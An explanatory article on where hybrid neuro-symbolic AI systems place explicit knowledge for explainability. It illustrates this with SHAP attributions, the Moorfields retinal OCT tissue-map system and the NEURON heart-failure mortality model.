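# Where to place explanation in hybrid AI systems: inputs, network or outputs

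## Hybrid AI systems and the three places for explanation

A hybrid AI system combines a learned model, usually a neural network, with explicit knowledge such as written rules, equations, an ontology (a formal vocabulary that records how a field's terms relate) or a program that solves logical problems. Researchers call a hybrid "neuro-symbolic" when it joins neural networks to logic. Some engineers build hybrids to reduce the amount of training data needed or to enforce safety rules. Others want decisions that people can follow, reasoning that a person can read any written rule used in a decision. How much of the decision the rule explains depends on where it sits in the system.

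### Networks, rules and hybrids

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs with known answers and shifting every weight a little in the direction that lowers a measure of error, the loss function. After enough repetitions, the network can turn photographs into labels or patient records into risk scores, often very accurately.

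An engineer can print every weight and redo every multiplication in this arithmetic, but the weights do not stand for anything that people have names for, and there are far too many to survey. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) refers to millions and even trillions of them. Training also favours any pattern that lowers the loss, including patterns nobody had in mind. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier for dogs and wolves that may label a dog a wolf because there is snow in the picture.

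A symbolic system instead uses statements whose meaning its makers fixed in advance, such as "if the income is below this line and the debt above that one, refuse the loan". MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, could list the rules that had led it to a diagnosis. Anyone can follow a decision tree given enough time, but as Beaudouin and colleagues point out, users need shortcuts to understand one with thousands of branches. The rule collections of early expert systems grew so tangled that computer scientists began to study how to explain them. Symbolic systems also work badly on raw data such as images, because nobody has managed to write rules for recognising even a cat from its pixels.

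Hybrid AI systems divide a task between their components. *A Review of Some Techniques for Inclusion of Domain-Knowledge* (Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepProbLog, a general framework for joining neural networks to probabilistic logic programs, and illustrates it with the addition of two handwritten digits. For each image, a neural network assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. A short logic program that defines addition then computes the sum. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5 and the system answers 13. Someone who inspects the intermediate values finds 8 + 5 = 13 and can tell that the program added correctly but the network misread the 3. The reason for the misreading is still as obscure as it would be in any other neural network.

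That limit applies to hybrids of this kind in general. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes that an explanation in such a system matches the symbolic computation exactly but does not explain how the neural component produced its symbols. A component here is one part of a hybrid with its own inputs and outputs, such as the digit reader. The limit matters well beyond toy arithmetic because the largest language models now routinely call on solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers.

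### Explaining a decision after the fact

Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how an entire algorithm works, from local explanations, which account for a particular decision. A bank gives a global explanation when it publishes a description of its credit model, including the data it uses and the goal of its training. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants a local explanation, and may ask which factors weighed most, whether a higher income would have changed the result, or why a neighbour with similar finances got the loan.

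It also matters whether an explanation is post hoc or by design. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after a finished model has made its decision. Explainability by design means building or training a system so that people can read part of its own working. Local explanations need not be post hoc, although Beaudouin and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. A decision tree, for example, gives a local explanation by design, namely the path the case took through the branches. A post hoc explanation can also be global, as when an analyst fits a small tree to imitate an entire trained network.

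Most post hoc methods produce feature attributions, which are scores that measure how much each input contributed to a given prediction. One family of methods gets these scores by changing the inputs and observing the output. LIME, an early example, creates many altered copies of a case, runs them through the network, and fits a simple model that imitates the network's behaviour near that case while using as few features as possible. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, refines this approach with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

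In an invented example, a bank's model uses three features to predict the risk that an applicant will default. The applicant has a low income, high debt and one missed payment. To see what each feature contributes, the analyst runs the model with some of the applicant's own values and uses a typical customer's values for the rest.

| Applicant's real values in use | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
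| Income | 25% |
| Debt | 30% |
| Missed payment | 35% |
| Income and debt | 45% |
| Income and missed payment | 40% |
| Debt and missed payment | 45% |
| All three | 60% |

Income's contribution depends on which features the analyst has already added. It raises the risk by 5 points if added first, 15 after the debt, 5 after the missed payment, and 15 after both. SHAP averages over all six orders in which the three features can be added, which gives income a score of (5 + 5 + 15 + 5 + 15 + 15) / 6 = 10 points. The same calculation gives 15 for the debt and 15 for the missed payment. The three scores add up to 40 points, the gap between the typical customer's 20% and the applicant's 60%.

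These numbers are correct, but they don't show how the features interact. In the table, low income and high debt together add ten points more than the two add separately. The model in effect contains a rule about the combination, and SHAP has split those ten points evenly between the two features. A second model with no such rule, which simply adds 10 points for the income, 15 for the debt and 15 for the missed payment, would produce the same scores. Suppose the bank refuses everyone above 42%, and the applicant asks whether paying the debt down to the typical level would help. That would lower the risk to 40% under the first model, so the applicant would get the loan, but only to 45% under the second, so the bank would refuse again. The applicant cannot tell from the scores which outcome to expect.

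Exact scores also require too much computation as the number of features grows. Three features require eight runs of the model and thirty require more than a billion, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the scores by sampling.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed. If an explanation of the dog-and-wolf classifier pointed to the animal's muzzle, most people would find it convincing, even if the network had relied on the snow. A person's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is faithful, but methods that imitate a network from outside offer little other evidence. Beaudouin and colleagues call such methods "an educated guess" at what happens inside the model.

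### The scheme of 2020

Beaudouin and colleagues traced the problem with post hoc explainers to how they process the input, which often differs from how the network does. LIME, for instance, works on a simplified description of each case, so it can miss the representations the network learned. They proposed putting explicit knowledge into the system that makes the decision, as one step in a longer procedure for deciding how much explanation a context warrants. They distinguished three places where the knowledge can go.

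At the inputs, knowledge is used to pre-process the data into a more structured or meaningful form before it reaches the network. Dash and colleagues give an example from chemistry. A logic program containing the definition of a benzene ring can give the network a set of yes-or-no statements, such as whether the molecule has three fused benzene rings, instead of a list of atoms and bonds. The network remains opaque, but any attribution now refers to a property that a chemist recognises. Someone has to define these properties beforehand, and there are very many possible ones.

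In the network itself, knowledge can take the form of structure: engineers lay out units and connections to mirror a set of expert rules, and training then refines them. It can also be a constraint, a formal rule that the system's values should satisfy. Beaudouin and colleagues mention facts about location, such as that the spleen lies below the heart and that drivers sit inside cars. Or it can enter through the training objective. von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, write the extended loss function as a weighted sum:

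$$\lambda_l \, L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda_r \, R + \lambda_k \, L_{\text{knowledge}}$$

Here $L_{\text{labels}}$ measures the error against known answers, $R$ discourages needless complexity, and $L_{\text{knowledge}}$ measures how badly the predictions violate a known law. The three $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. In a model of a lake, the law might be that deeper water is at least as dense as the water above it. Training then penalises every prediction that violates this law, even for measurements with no known answer, because the penalty depends only on the input and the prediction.

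At the outputs, rules written by experts can filter the network's proposals, or a statistical method can attach a confidence score to each decision. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, sketch a rule-based check for drug manufacturing. A language model classifies a production fault as minor, major or critical based on a report. A symbolic layer verifies that the answer is one of these three values and that a critical fault triggers the mandatory notice to the regulator. If the check fails, the layer sends the task back with the name of the violated constraint, which gives a precise and readable reason for the rejection. The check does not catch a fault that the language model wrongly classifies as minor if the answer is in the correct format.

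Beaudouin and colleagues wrote that their diagram showed the three approaches "in extremely simplified form", as their own examples show. One hybrid they described has a rule that a robot must not come "too close" to a human, and uses a learning method to determine from examples what "too close" means in a given setting. The learned part sits inside the rule, which is roughly the reverse of the diagram. They also called the range of possible hybrids almost unlimited.

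A Télécom Paris web page summarising the work makes a more serious simplification when it describes hybrid approaches as attempts to "put explainability in the model itself". Strictly, that fits only the middle place, the network. A filter at the outputs leaves the network unchanged, and a better description of the molecule at the inputs changes it only because the network trains on that description. These two approaches have a smaller but still useful advantage over post hoc methods. The knowledge they add helps produce the decision, so an account of that part records how the decision was made instead of estimating it.

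Knowledge placed inside the network may or may not help explain a prediction. Marra and colleagues distinguish hybrids that keep the symbolic component explicit from hybrids that turn the knowledge into a training objective. If the system still applies the rule when it decides a case, a person can inspect how the predicted symbols led to the answer. If the rule served only as a penalty during training, it remains only through its effect on the weights. The lake model will probably respect the law of density, but no individual prediction shows how the law affected it, and the penalty does not guarantee that future predictions will comply. The 2020 scheme puts both kinds of system in the same place, although they differ greatly in how well a person can explain their predictions.

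### Two other ways to divide the field

Other researchers have covered the same subject without focusing on explanation. Dash and colleagues find that knowledge can change how a neural network is made by altering the input data, the loss function or the architecture, meaning the network's structure and parameters. They have no category for outputs because they explicitly exclude the later use of the finished network. Von Rueden and colleagues follow the stages of machine learning and identify four places where knowledge can enter: the training data; the hypothesis set, which is the range of functions the chosen architecture can represent; the learning algorithm, which includes the loss function; and the final hypothesis, which is the trained model. Engineers can compare the trained model's predictions with known constraints and discard those that conflict.

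| What the knowledge changes | Beaudouin and colleagues | Dash and colleagues | von Rueden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Inputs | Input | Training data |
| The structure of the network | Network | Architecture | Hypothesis set |
| The loss function | Network | Loss function | Learning algorithm |
| The finished model's predictions | Outputs | No category | Final hypothesis |

The rows of the table match less neatly than they appear to. Von Rueden and colleagues count simulated examples as knowledge in the training data. A physics engine produces extra cases, and the network learns from these along with the real ones. This may well improve accuracy, but the simulator is no longer in use when a new case arrives, so it provides no information about that case. By contrast, pre-processing, as Beaudouin and colleagues use the term, acts on every input, including the one whose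 outcome somebody wants explained.

A method for judging the sentiment of sentences shows how much the divisions can differ. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016), Hu, Ma and colleagues wanted a network to learn from labelled examples and logical rules at the same time. Their rule for this task, set out in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (2018), is that a sentence of the form "A but B" should have the same sentiment as B. For "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", if the network gives the part after "but" a 0.9 probability of being positive, then labelling the whole sentence positive satisfies the rule to degree 0.9, and labelling it negative satisfies it to degree 0.1.

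Training involves two models. A "teacher" combines the network's current predictions with the rule. The "student", which is the network itself, then learns to match both the true labels and the teacher, by minimising

$$\pi \, H(p, P_{\text{true}}) + (1 - \pi) \, H(p, q)$$

where $p$ stands for the student's predictions, $P_{\text{true}}$ for the correct labels and $q$ for the teacher's predictions. $H$ measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, and $\pi$ sets the balance between labels and teacher. The procedure repeats, with a new teacher each round, until the rule has passed into the student's weights.

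Dash and colleagues classify this method under the loss function because that is what the formula changes. Von Rueden and colleagues classify it under the learning algorithm for the same reason, and also under the hypothesis set because they regard the teacher and student as a parallel network architecture. In the 2020 scheme of Beaudouin and colleagues, it would belong to the network. The 2018 paper also describes a second technique from the same work, projection, which applies the rule directly to a trained model. When the rule is used this way to correct the model's predictions, it belongs to the outputs in the scheme of Beaudouin and colleagues and to the final hypothesis in that of von Rueden and colleagues, and it falls outside the survey by Dash and colleagues.

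For a reader who wants to know why the system classified a sentence as positive, the choice of technique matters more than any of these labels. With projection, the reader can see the rule's effect by comparing the predictions before and after the rule is applied, whereas a student network that learned the rule during training outputs only a prediction.

The border between inputs and network is equally unclear. Some medical systems use an attention mechanism, a set of learned weights that determine how much each item counts, to draw on a graph of medical knowledge while processing a patient's record. Dash and colleagues list one such system under changes to the input. Von Rueden and colleagues place such methods in the hypothesis set because the enrichment itself has trainable parameters. Both choices are defensible. The 2020 division into three places is best treated as a rough guide. It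 is useful because it covers explanation, which the more exact surveys mostly do not; Dash and colleagues say that most of the work they cover aims at better predictions.

### How much of the research is about explanation

Only a minority of research on neuro-symbolic AI deals with explanation, even though the field has a reputation for being explainable. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*, Colelough and Regli (2025) searched for peer-reviewed papers from 2020 to 2024 and kept 167 of the 1,428 they found. Of these, 28% dealt with explainability and trustworthiness, compared with 63% for learning and inference and 44% for knowledge representation. (A paper could count under several headings.) Colelough and Regli selected papers partly on whether their code had been published, which may have skewed the sample in either direction. They also put explainability and trustworthiness in a single category,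 so the share of papers about explanation alone is, if anything, lower. The field also has no settled boundary, and *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, a survey, cites the lack of a clear definition as one of the reasons it was written.

Stan and colleagues looked only at work that uses symbolic methods to explain or constrain deep networks, and found 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025. They sort the studies by when symbols come in. In 79 studies researchers extracted rules from a network after training, in 71 they injected knowledge during training, and in 123 they built systems in which networks and symbols work together throughout. Since 2020 the balance has shifted from extraction towards the other two approaches, which is where Beaudouin and colleagues saw the field heading. Very few of the studies tested explanations on people, however, so for most of these systems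 there is no evidence that rules a person could read in principle helped a doctor or a loan applicant understand a decision.

Because the categories fit loosely, it is more useful to compare individual systems, and four questions help. What knowledge did the designers add, and where? What can a person now read that they could not read before? What is still unexplained? Did the added knowledge reduce accuracy or require extra labour? The last question is easy to overlook. Experts have to write the rules or define the vocabulary, and a network that predicts named concepts usually needs people to label those concepts in the training data. Marra and colleagues also warn that wrong or overly strict constraints can make a system perform worse.

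All four questions have short answers for the digit adder. Its designers put the definition of addition between the network's reading of the images and the final sum. A person can see which two digits the system added, but how the network read each image stays unexplained. Writing the definition took little work because it is one line of arithmetic. The greater burden is computation during training. To learn from an example labelled only with the sum 8, the training procedure has to consider nine different pairs of digits, and the number of possibilities grows very fast with longer numbers.

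## On the inputs: turning an eye scan into a tissue map before diagnosis

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses reflected near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of the back of the eye, detailed enough to show the separate layers of the retina. Clinics use it to judge how urgently a patient needs treatment. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that makes this judgement in two steps. A segmentation network turns the scan into a map that labels the tissue at every point. A classification network then receives only the map and proposes a referral, so the map is the output of one network and the input to the other. The networks are old, but the study is still useful because the team also built a network that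 did the same job without a map.

### How experts' knowledge gets into the map

The map uses fifteen labels. Some name normal anatomy, such as the neurosensory retina (the light-sensing tissue with its nerve layers) and the pigment epithelium, a thin band beneath it. Others name signs of disease, including fluid inside the retina, fluid under it and three kinds of detachment of the pigment epithelium. Three labels mark faults in the image, such as the gap that a blink leaves. Each label has a written definition. For example, fluid inside the retina is defined as round or oval dark areas within the neurosensory retina.

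Ophthalmologists coloured in these labels by hand on 877 scans, and a senior colleague reviewed and edited the results. A scan has 128 slices, so they coloured only about three from each, choosing those that best showed the disease. This took about as much work as colouring 21 whole scans but covered a much wider range of patients. During training, the segmentation network received nine neighbouring slices at a time and gave each point in the middle slice a probability for every label. The loss function measured how far these probabilities were from the ophthalmologists' colouring.

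The experts supplied categories and examples, and the network learned to recognise fluid from these without a written rule. The resulting map is less dependable than the output of a logic program that finds benzene rings in a molecule during pre-processing. The program applies an exact definition, whereas the network can mistake a patch of weak signal for a hole.

To train the classification network, the team ran the finished segmentation network on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients. They paired the resulting maps with diagnoses and referral decisions from hospital records and clinicians' reviews. The classification network outputs probabilities for four levels of referral (urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only) and for ten diagnostic labels, including "normal".

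Some parts of a scan are too blurred for anyone to say what tissue they show. The team therefore trained five copies of the segmentation network, each with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The five maps of a scan match where the image is clear and differ where several readings are plausible. A doctor can flip through them in a viewer and see the doubtful regions change colour. Five copies of the classification network then process each of the five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

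### Three patients

A 72-year-old man came to the hospital with reduced vision in his left eye. The map of his scan showed an irregular raised area of the pigment epithelium, which the system labelled as a detachment containing blood vessels and fibrous tissue. Fluid lay under the retina around the detachment's lower edge, a sign that the vessels were leaking. The classification network used this map to diagnose choroidal neovascularisation, the growth of new vessels from the layer beneath the retina. This growth defines the "wet" form of age-related macular degeneration and can destroy sight quickly, so the system correctly proposed an urgent referral. A doctor can check the proposal by scrolling to the relevant slice and comparing the coloured patches with the grey image beside them.

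The system was wrong about an 84-year-old man with advanced geographic atrophy, a loss of the pigment epithelium that occurs in late "dry" macular degeneration. His records called for a routine referral. The system recognised the atrophy but proposed an urgent referral because new vessels might also be present. His map contained bright material between the retina and the pigment epithelium, which can remain after earlier vessel growth. The map shows the doctor which patch of tissue to look at, but not whether that patch led to the urgent referral. An engineer could test this by erasing the patch from the map and running the classification network again, but De Fauw and colleagues did not report such a test.

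In another patient, part of the scan had a weak signal, and some of the five maps showed a partial hole in the retina that did not exist. The system's outputs were split between "normal" and a routine referral. The map was useful as an explanation because a doctor could see the mistake in it and disregard the system's proposal.

### Whether the map cost accuracy

De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 997 new patients and determined the correct referral from each patient's full records, including what doctors learned after the scan. The system chose the wrong level of referral for 55 patients, or 5.5%. Working from the same scans, the two best of four retina specialists had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly different from the system's. The other two specialists and four optometrists did significantly worse. When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the clinical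 notes, five of the eight came close to the system's performance. The system never assigned a patient who needed urgent referral to observation only.

The most important comparison for explanation is with the network that had no map. The team adapted the classification network's design slightly to accept raw scans and trained it on the same 14,884 cases. Its error rate was 5.5%, the same as the two-stage system's. The readable system therefore showed no measurable loss of accuracy in this test, although people often assume such systems must be less accurate. A small loss could have gone undetected, because by the team's calculation a competitor's error rate had to fall below 3.9% or rise above 7.3% to differ significantly from the system's. The two-stage system also averaged 25 results per scan, while the end-to-end network averaged five, which may have helped the two-stage system slightly.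 It did require more labour, since ophthalmologists had to colour roughly 2,600 slices that the end-to-end network did not need.

Some of that labour proved useful when the team tested the system on the hospital's other main scanner, a Spectralis, whose scans have higher contrast. The team had trained everything on scans from a Topcon machine, and the system chose the wrong referral for 46.6% of 116 Spectralis patients. The maps showed that the segmentation network had labelled the unfamiliar contrast as extra layers of retina, and the outputs of its five copies differed widely. Ophthalmologists coloured 527 slices from 152 Spectralis scans, which the team used to retrain the segmentation network, adding a small branch for each type of scanner and leaving the classification network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 of the 116 patients. Five specialists who also had the clinical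 notes had error rates between 1.7% and 3.4%.

The map let the engineers locate a fault and repair it without collecting any new referral decisions for training. An end-to-end network would probably have needed many such decisions from the new scanner, but this is a guess, because De Fauw and colleagues gave no results for theirs on Spectralis scans. In a smaller trial on 61 scans from a third type of machine, retraining with only six coloured scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

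### What a doctor can check

The map lets a doctor check whether the fluid is really there, but how reliable that check is depends on the finding. In *A Visual Grounding Benchmark for Retinal OCT with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Fecso, Morano and colleagues (2026) had ophthalmologists draw boxes around thirteen kinds of finding on OCT slices, and obtained a second, independent reading for 84 of the slices. They scored the agreement with F1, a measure that is high only if most of the boxes are right and few findings are missing. Agreement was 90% for holes in the macula (the central part of the retina) and 71% for fluid under the retina, but only 16% for epiretinal membrane, a thin film on the retina's inner surface. Doctors can therefore check some labels with confidence, but might well disagree with each other about others.

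Two things stay opaque: why the segmentation network, an ordinary neural network trained on examples, drew the map as it did, and how the classification network weighed the tissues in it. The team avoided the second problem for two conditions, epiretinal membrane and drusen (small deposits under the retina), by judging their presence directly from the volume of tissue with the matching label. Anyone who accepts the map can follow that step completely. These two conditions had the lowest scores of the ten, although both scored above 96% on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

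An experiment with this system suggests that the hidden weighing matters in practice. In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) asked 30 optometrists at Moorfields to diagnose 30 cases each. For ten cases they had no help from AI, for ten they saw the system's diagnosis, and for ten they saw the diagnosis and the tissue map. Their answers agreed with the reference diagnosis 81% of the time without AI, 75% with the AI diagnosis and 68% with both. They also reported trusting the AI more when they had the map.

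The map lowered the optometrists' accuracy mainly when the system's diagnosis was right. In those cases, 199 of 210 answers were correct without the map and 174 of 210 with it. The system correctly diagnosed one patient's eye as normal, but its map marked a few small areas of epiretinal membrane, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. It also correctly diagnosed another patient with dry macular degeneration, but the map marked small pockets of fluid, and eleven optometrists diagnosed the wet form. In both cases the classification network reached the right answer from a map that contained misleading patches. The optometrists could see the patches but had no way to see how little they had affected the network's diagnosis.

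These figures overstate the danger in ordinary use. Carmichael and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the system was wrong (20%) or undecided (40%), which are much rarer in a clinic. The three conditions also used different patients, matched for diagnosis and difficulty, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. And the optometrists saw an average of the five maps, which hid the disagreements that would have warned them about doubtful regions. Even so, the study is a rare test of a readable input on its intended readers, and it does not support the idea that showing more of how a system works automatically improves decisions.

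### Findings that have no label

A fixed vocabulary also limits what the system can take into account. The map allows one label per point, so it cannot record that a piece of tissue is both retina and slightly inflamed. It also treats all the normal layers of the retina as one tissue. De Fauw and colleagues acknowledged that this could be a problem for diseases such as glaucoma and dementia, where the thickness of the nerve fibre layer may matter. Several findings in the list that Fecso and colleagues used, such as hard exudates and small bright spots called hyperreflective foci, have no label of their own and would be labelled as neurosensory retina under the 2018 definitions. The end-to-end network had access to all this detail and made just as many errors, so the omissions probably did little harm to the four-way referral decision, though they could matter a great deal for another task.

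One remedy is to give the network the scan as well as the map. *iERM* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2023) does this to grade the severity of epiretinal membrane. Its classification network takes eight input channels, three from the original image and five from a map of the retina's layers. Compared with a network that had only the image, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 82.9% on their own test data, from 84.0% to 87.0% on scans from a second centre and from 73.5% to 79.4% on scans from Japan. But adding the scan weakens the explanation. Everything that influenced the referral in the Moorfields system is somewhere in the map, whereas the network in iERM may have relied on something in the image that the map does not show, and a doctor cannot tell whether it did.

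The levels of referral are also a fixed vocabulary, and they caused problems when the Moorfields system was tested outside the hospital. *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports the HERMES trial, which tested the system on people whom high-street optometrists in the UK wanted to refer. The system could process the scans of only 204 of 396 participants. Among those, it caught 96% of the people who needed a referral but correctly cleared only 20% of those who did not. The second figure is uncertain (plausibly between 8% and 37%) because few participants needed no referral. The system caught 74% of the people who needed an urgent referral and correctly ruled out urgency in 90% of those who did not. Overall, it did about as well as the optometrists and worse than hospital specialists.

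The system assigns each diagnosis a level of urgency by rules its makers set in advance; every case of choroidal neovascularisation, for instance, is urgent. In the longer report on the trial, *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals* (2025), Sharma and colleagues also compared the system's decisions with these rules. The decisions matched the rules more closely than they matched clinicians' judgement, so much of the disagreement with clinicians seems to be about the rules rather than about what is in the eye. A tissue map cannot show a disagreement of that kind, and the researchers could find it only because the rules were written down.

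### Large pretrained models

Much of the recent work on retinal scans does not use a tissue map. Researchers start from a large model that has learned general features from a huge collection of images, then train it further on a particular diagnosis. *Full end-to-end diagnostic workflow automation of 3D OCT* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called FOCUS. It analyses each slice with a pretrained model and combines the results into one diagnosis, giving more weight to slices with clear evidence. Its F1 score for diagnosis was 94.4% on patients from the centres that supplied its training data, and between 90.2% and 95.2% at outside centres. In a comparison with nine clinicians, it scored 93.5% against their 91.4%. These results do not show that FOCUS is more accurate than the Moorfields system, because the patients, diseases and measures differ.

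Zhang and colleagues criticise the older design for depending on segmentation and on clean, standardised scans. The many unusable scans in HERMES fit that criticism, although an end-to-end network trained on one make of scanner could fail on them too. FOCUS does not give a readable account of its diagnoses, which its developers leave to future versions.

Size alone does not seem to improve accuracy much on this kind of task. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) compared thirteen model configurations on OCT classification. RETFound, a well-known model pretrained on retinal images, reached 97.3%, while a general-purpose pretrained network a tenth of its size reached 98.0%. With scores this close to 100%, a hospital has little reason to prefer one design over another for its accuracy.

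In at least one related task, a network given a readable input can still perform about as well as networks given the images. In *Interpretable Retinal Disease Prediction Using Biology-Informed Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, Lux, Berger and colleagues (2025) took scans from a type of OCT that shows blood vessels and turned each one into a graph. Its nodes stand for vessel segments, the gaps between capillaries and the vessel-free zone at the centre of the retina. A second network then used the graph to determine the stage of diabetic eye disease. Its performance levelled off at about 84%, as did that of networks that worked from the images, on the same scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Lux and colleagues note that classifiers based on a few known measurements often lose a great deal of information, but their graph apparently kept enough of it for this task.

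One weakness of readable intermediate steps is that errors can grow from one step to the next. In *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted maps of retinal vessels into eleven measurements for a classifier, then made small, controlled changes to the maps. Some local errors became much larger in the measurements. This is hard to predict from a single score for the map's quality. For example, two images both scored about 0.74, but in one the errors were mostly along the edges of vessels, while in the other many thin vessels were missing. An engineer can still trace an error from the map to the decision, because every measurement has a definition, and Yan and colleagues made five of the eleven measurements less sensitive to errors in the map.

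For a model without such a step, the usual explanation is a post hoc heatmap that colours the regions of the image that most affected the output. *Deep Learning for Multi‐Disease OCT Classification in Clinical Retina Practice* (Rezaee, Farsi and Ghayoumi Zadeh, 2026) reports 98.6% accuracy on eight categories. A retina specialist reviewed the heatmaps, which highlighted plausible regions, but the paper describes heatmaps as supporting evidence, not proof of how the network reasons. A heatmap can direct a doctor to a region, but it does not show whether the network found fluid, a membrane or only a change in brightness there.

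Models that handle both images and language can name a finding and draw a box around it, so they seem to combine the strengths of both designs. *RetiBridge* (2025) trains such a model on 31 OCT measurements to write out the steps from measurements to diagnosis. A clinician can check the stated measurements against the scan. But the model also receives the images, so the diagnosis may rest on something the written steps leave out.

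The benchmark by Fecso and colleagues shows that models can be much better at recognizing a finding than at locating it. Of the 27 open models tested, the best at judging whether a finding was present reached 73% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The best at locating findings had an F1 score of only 24%. A smaller model that the team trained specially on retinal scans reached 34%. On the slices with two human readings, it scored 31%, while the agreement between the readings was 41%. It could tell whether drusen were present with 83% balanced accuracy but scored 29% at locating them. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, which may do better. A misplaced box is weak evidence that a model's answer is wrong, because these models can answer correctly without locating anything. In the Moorfields system, the classification network does use the tissue map, so a doctor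 who finds a wrong patch on it has a reason to doubt the referral.

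## On the inputs: adding a medical vocabulary to heart-failure records

In the Moorfields system, the tissue map replaced the eye scan as the classifier's input. Designers can also keep the original data and add knowledge alongside it. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026) do this in NEURON, a system that predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital.

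The records come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised intensive-care stays. Of the 13,659 stays in the study, 2,103 ended in death. Each record starts with 18 items that an earlier study had picked out of 143 candidates, all from the first 24 hours. They include age, heart rate, urine output, the lowest oxygen level, and whether the patient was receiving any of four drugs that support the heart or the blood pressure. The team added information from SNOMED CT, an ontology that hospitals use to record clinical findings in standard terms. Its terms form a graph of "is-a" links. For example, viral pneumonia is a pneumonia, and pneumonia is a lung disease.

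### Two ways to turn a vocabulary into numbers

A model that predicts risk needs numbers, so the team had to translate each patient's SNOMED terms. They did it in two ways.

In the first, a method called Node2Vec gives every term in the graph a vector, which is a list of numbers. It takes many random walks along the links and adjusts the vectors until terms that often appear close together on these walks have similar ones. Viral and bacterial pneumonia end up near each other and far from a broken wrist. Since a patient usually has many terms, the team averaged the terms' vectors, using a formula from text search (TF-IDF) that gives more weight to terms few other patients have. This produced a single vector of 32 numbers for each hospital admission.

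The second translation counts how many of the patient's terms fall into each of a set of SNOMED categories. The team chose the broad categories by hand, and software picked a second, narrower level from the terms beneath them. A patient with acute kidney injury, chronic kidney disease and pneumonia might have a 2 under kidney disorders and a 1 under lung disorders.

### What the vocabulary added to the predictions

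Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured performance mainly by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide here because about 85% of the patients survived, so a program could reach that accuracy by predicting survival for everyone.

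After dropping stays with too many missing values, the team trained on 9,294 stays and tested on 3,951, with no patient in both sets. They tried four models: XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees; a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network; an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it; and a support vector machine, which separates the two groups of patients with a boundary.

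| Model | 18 clinical items | With vectors added | With vectors and counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

All four models did significantly better with the full set of inputs than with the 18 items alone, but the gains were modest. XGBoost would put about 77 out of 100 pairs of patients in the right order instead of 73. At the cut-off the team used, though, it flagged slightly fewer of the patients who died, 18% with the vocabulary compared with 20% without it. A lower cut-off would catch more of these patients but also raise more false alarms.

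It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the ontology. The 18 items contain no diagnoses, so adding SNOMED terms gave the models new facts about each patient as well as knowledge of how those facts relate. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to test a model that received the same terms as a yes-or-no list, without the graph, and they report no such comparison. Timing could also matter, because the 18 items come from the first day but the paper mentions no such limit for the SNOMED codes. Hospitals usually settle diagnosis codes after a patient leaves, so some codes may record complications from late in the stay, when the outcome was already becoming clear.

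### Thirty-two numbers without names

A doctor can look up the meaning of every link in SNOMED CT, but the vectors don't preserve those meanings. Node2Vec only controls how the vectors of different terms relate to one another. Running it again from a different random start could give kidney failure 32 completely different numbers but the same neighbours. The seventeenth number in a patient's vector therefore has no particular meaning, and averaging over all the patient's terms makes it even harder to interpret. A doctor can't check that number against anything in the patient, as they could check a tissue map against the scan it came from.

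This becomes a problem when somebody asks for an explanation. The team explained the predictions with SHAP, which gives a score to each of the 32 unnamed numbers. They merged these into a single factor, saying that the vectors provide "predictive accuracy but not narrative clarity". A doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk is high may therefore learn that a general summary of the patient's terms raised it, but not which term was responsible. The counts don't have this problem. If the count of kidney disorders has a high score, the doctor knows what the score refers to and can check the count against the record.

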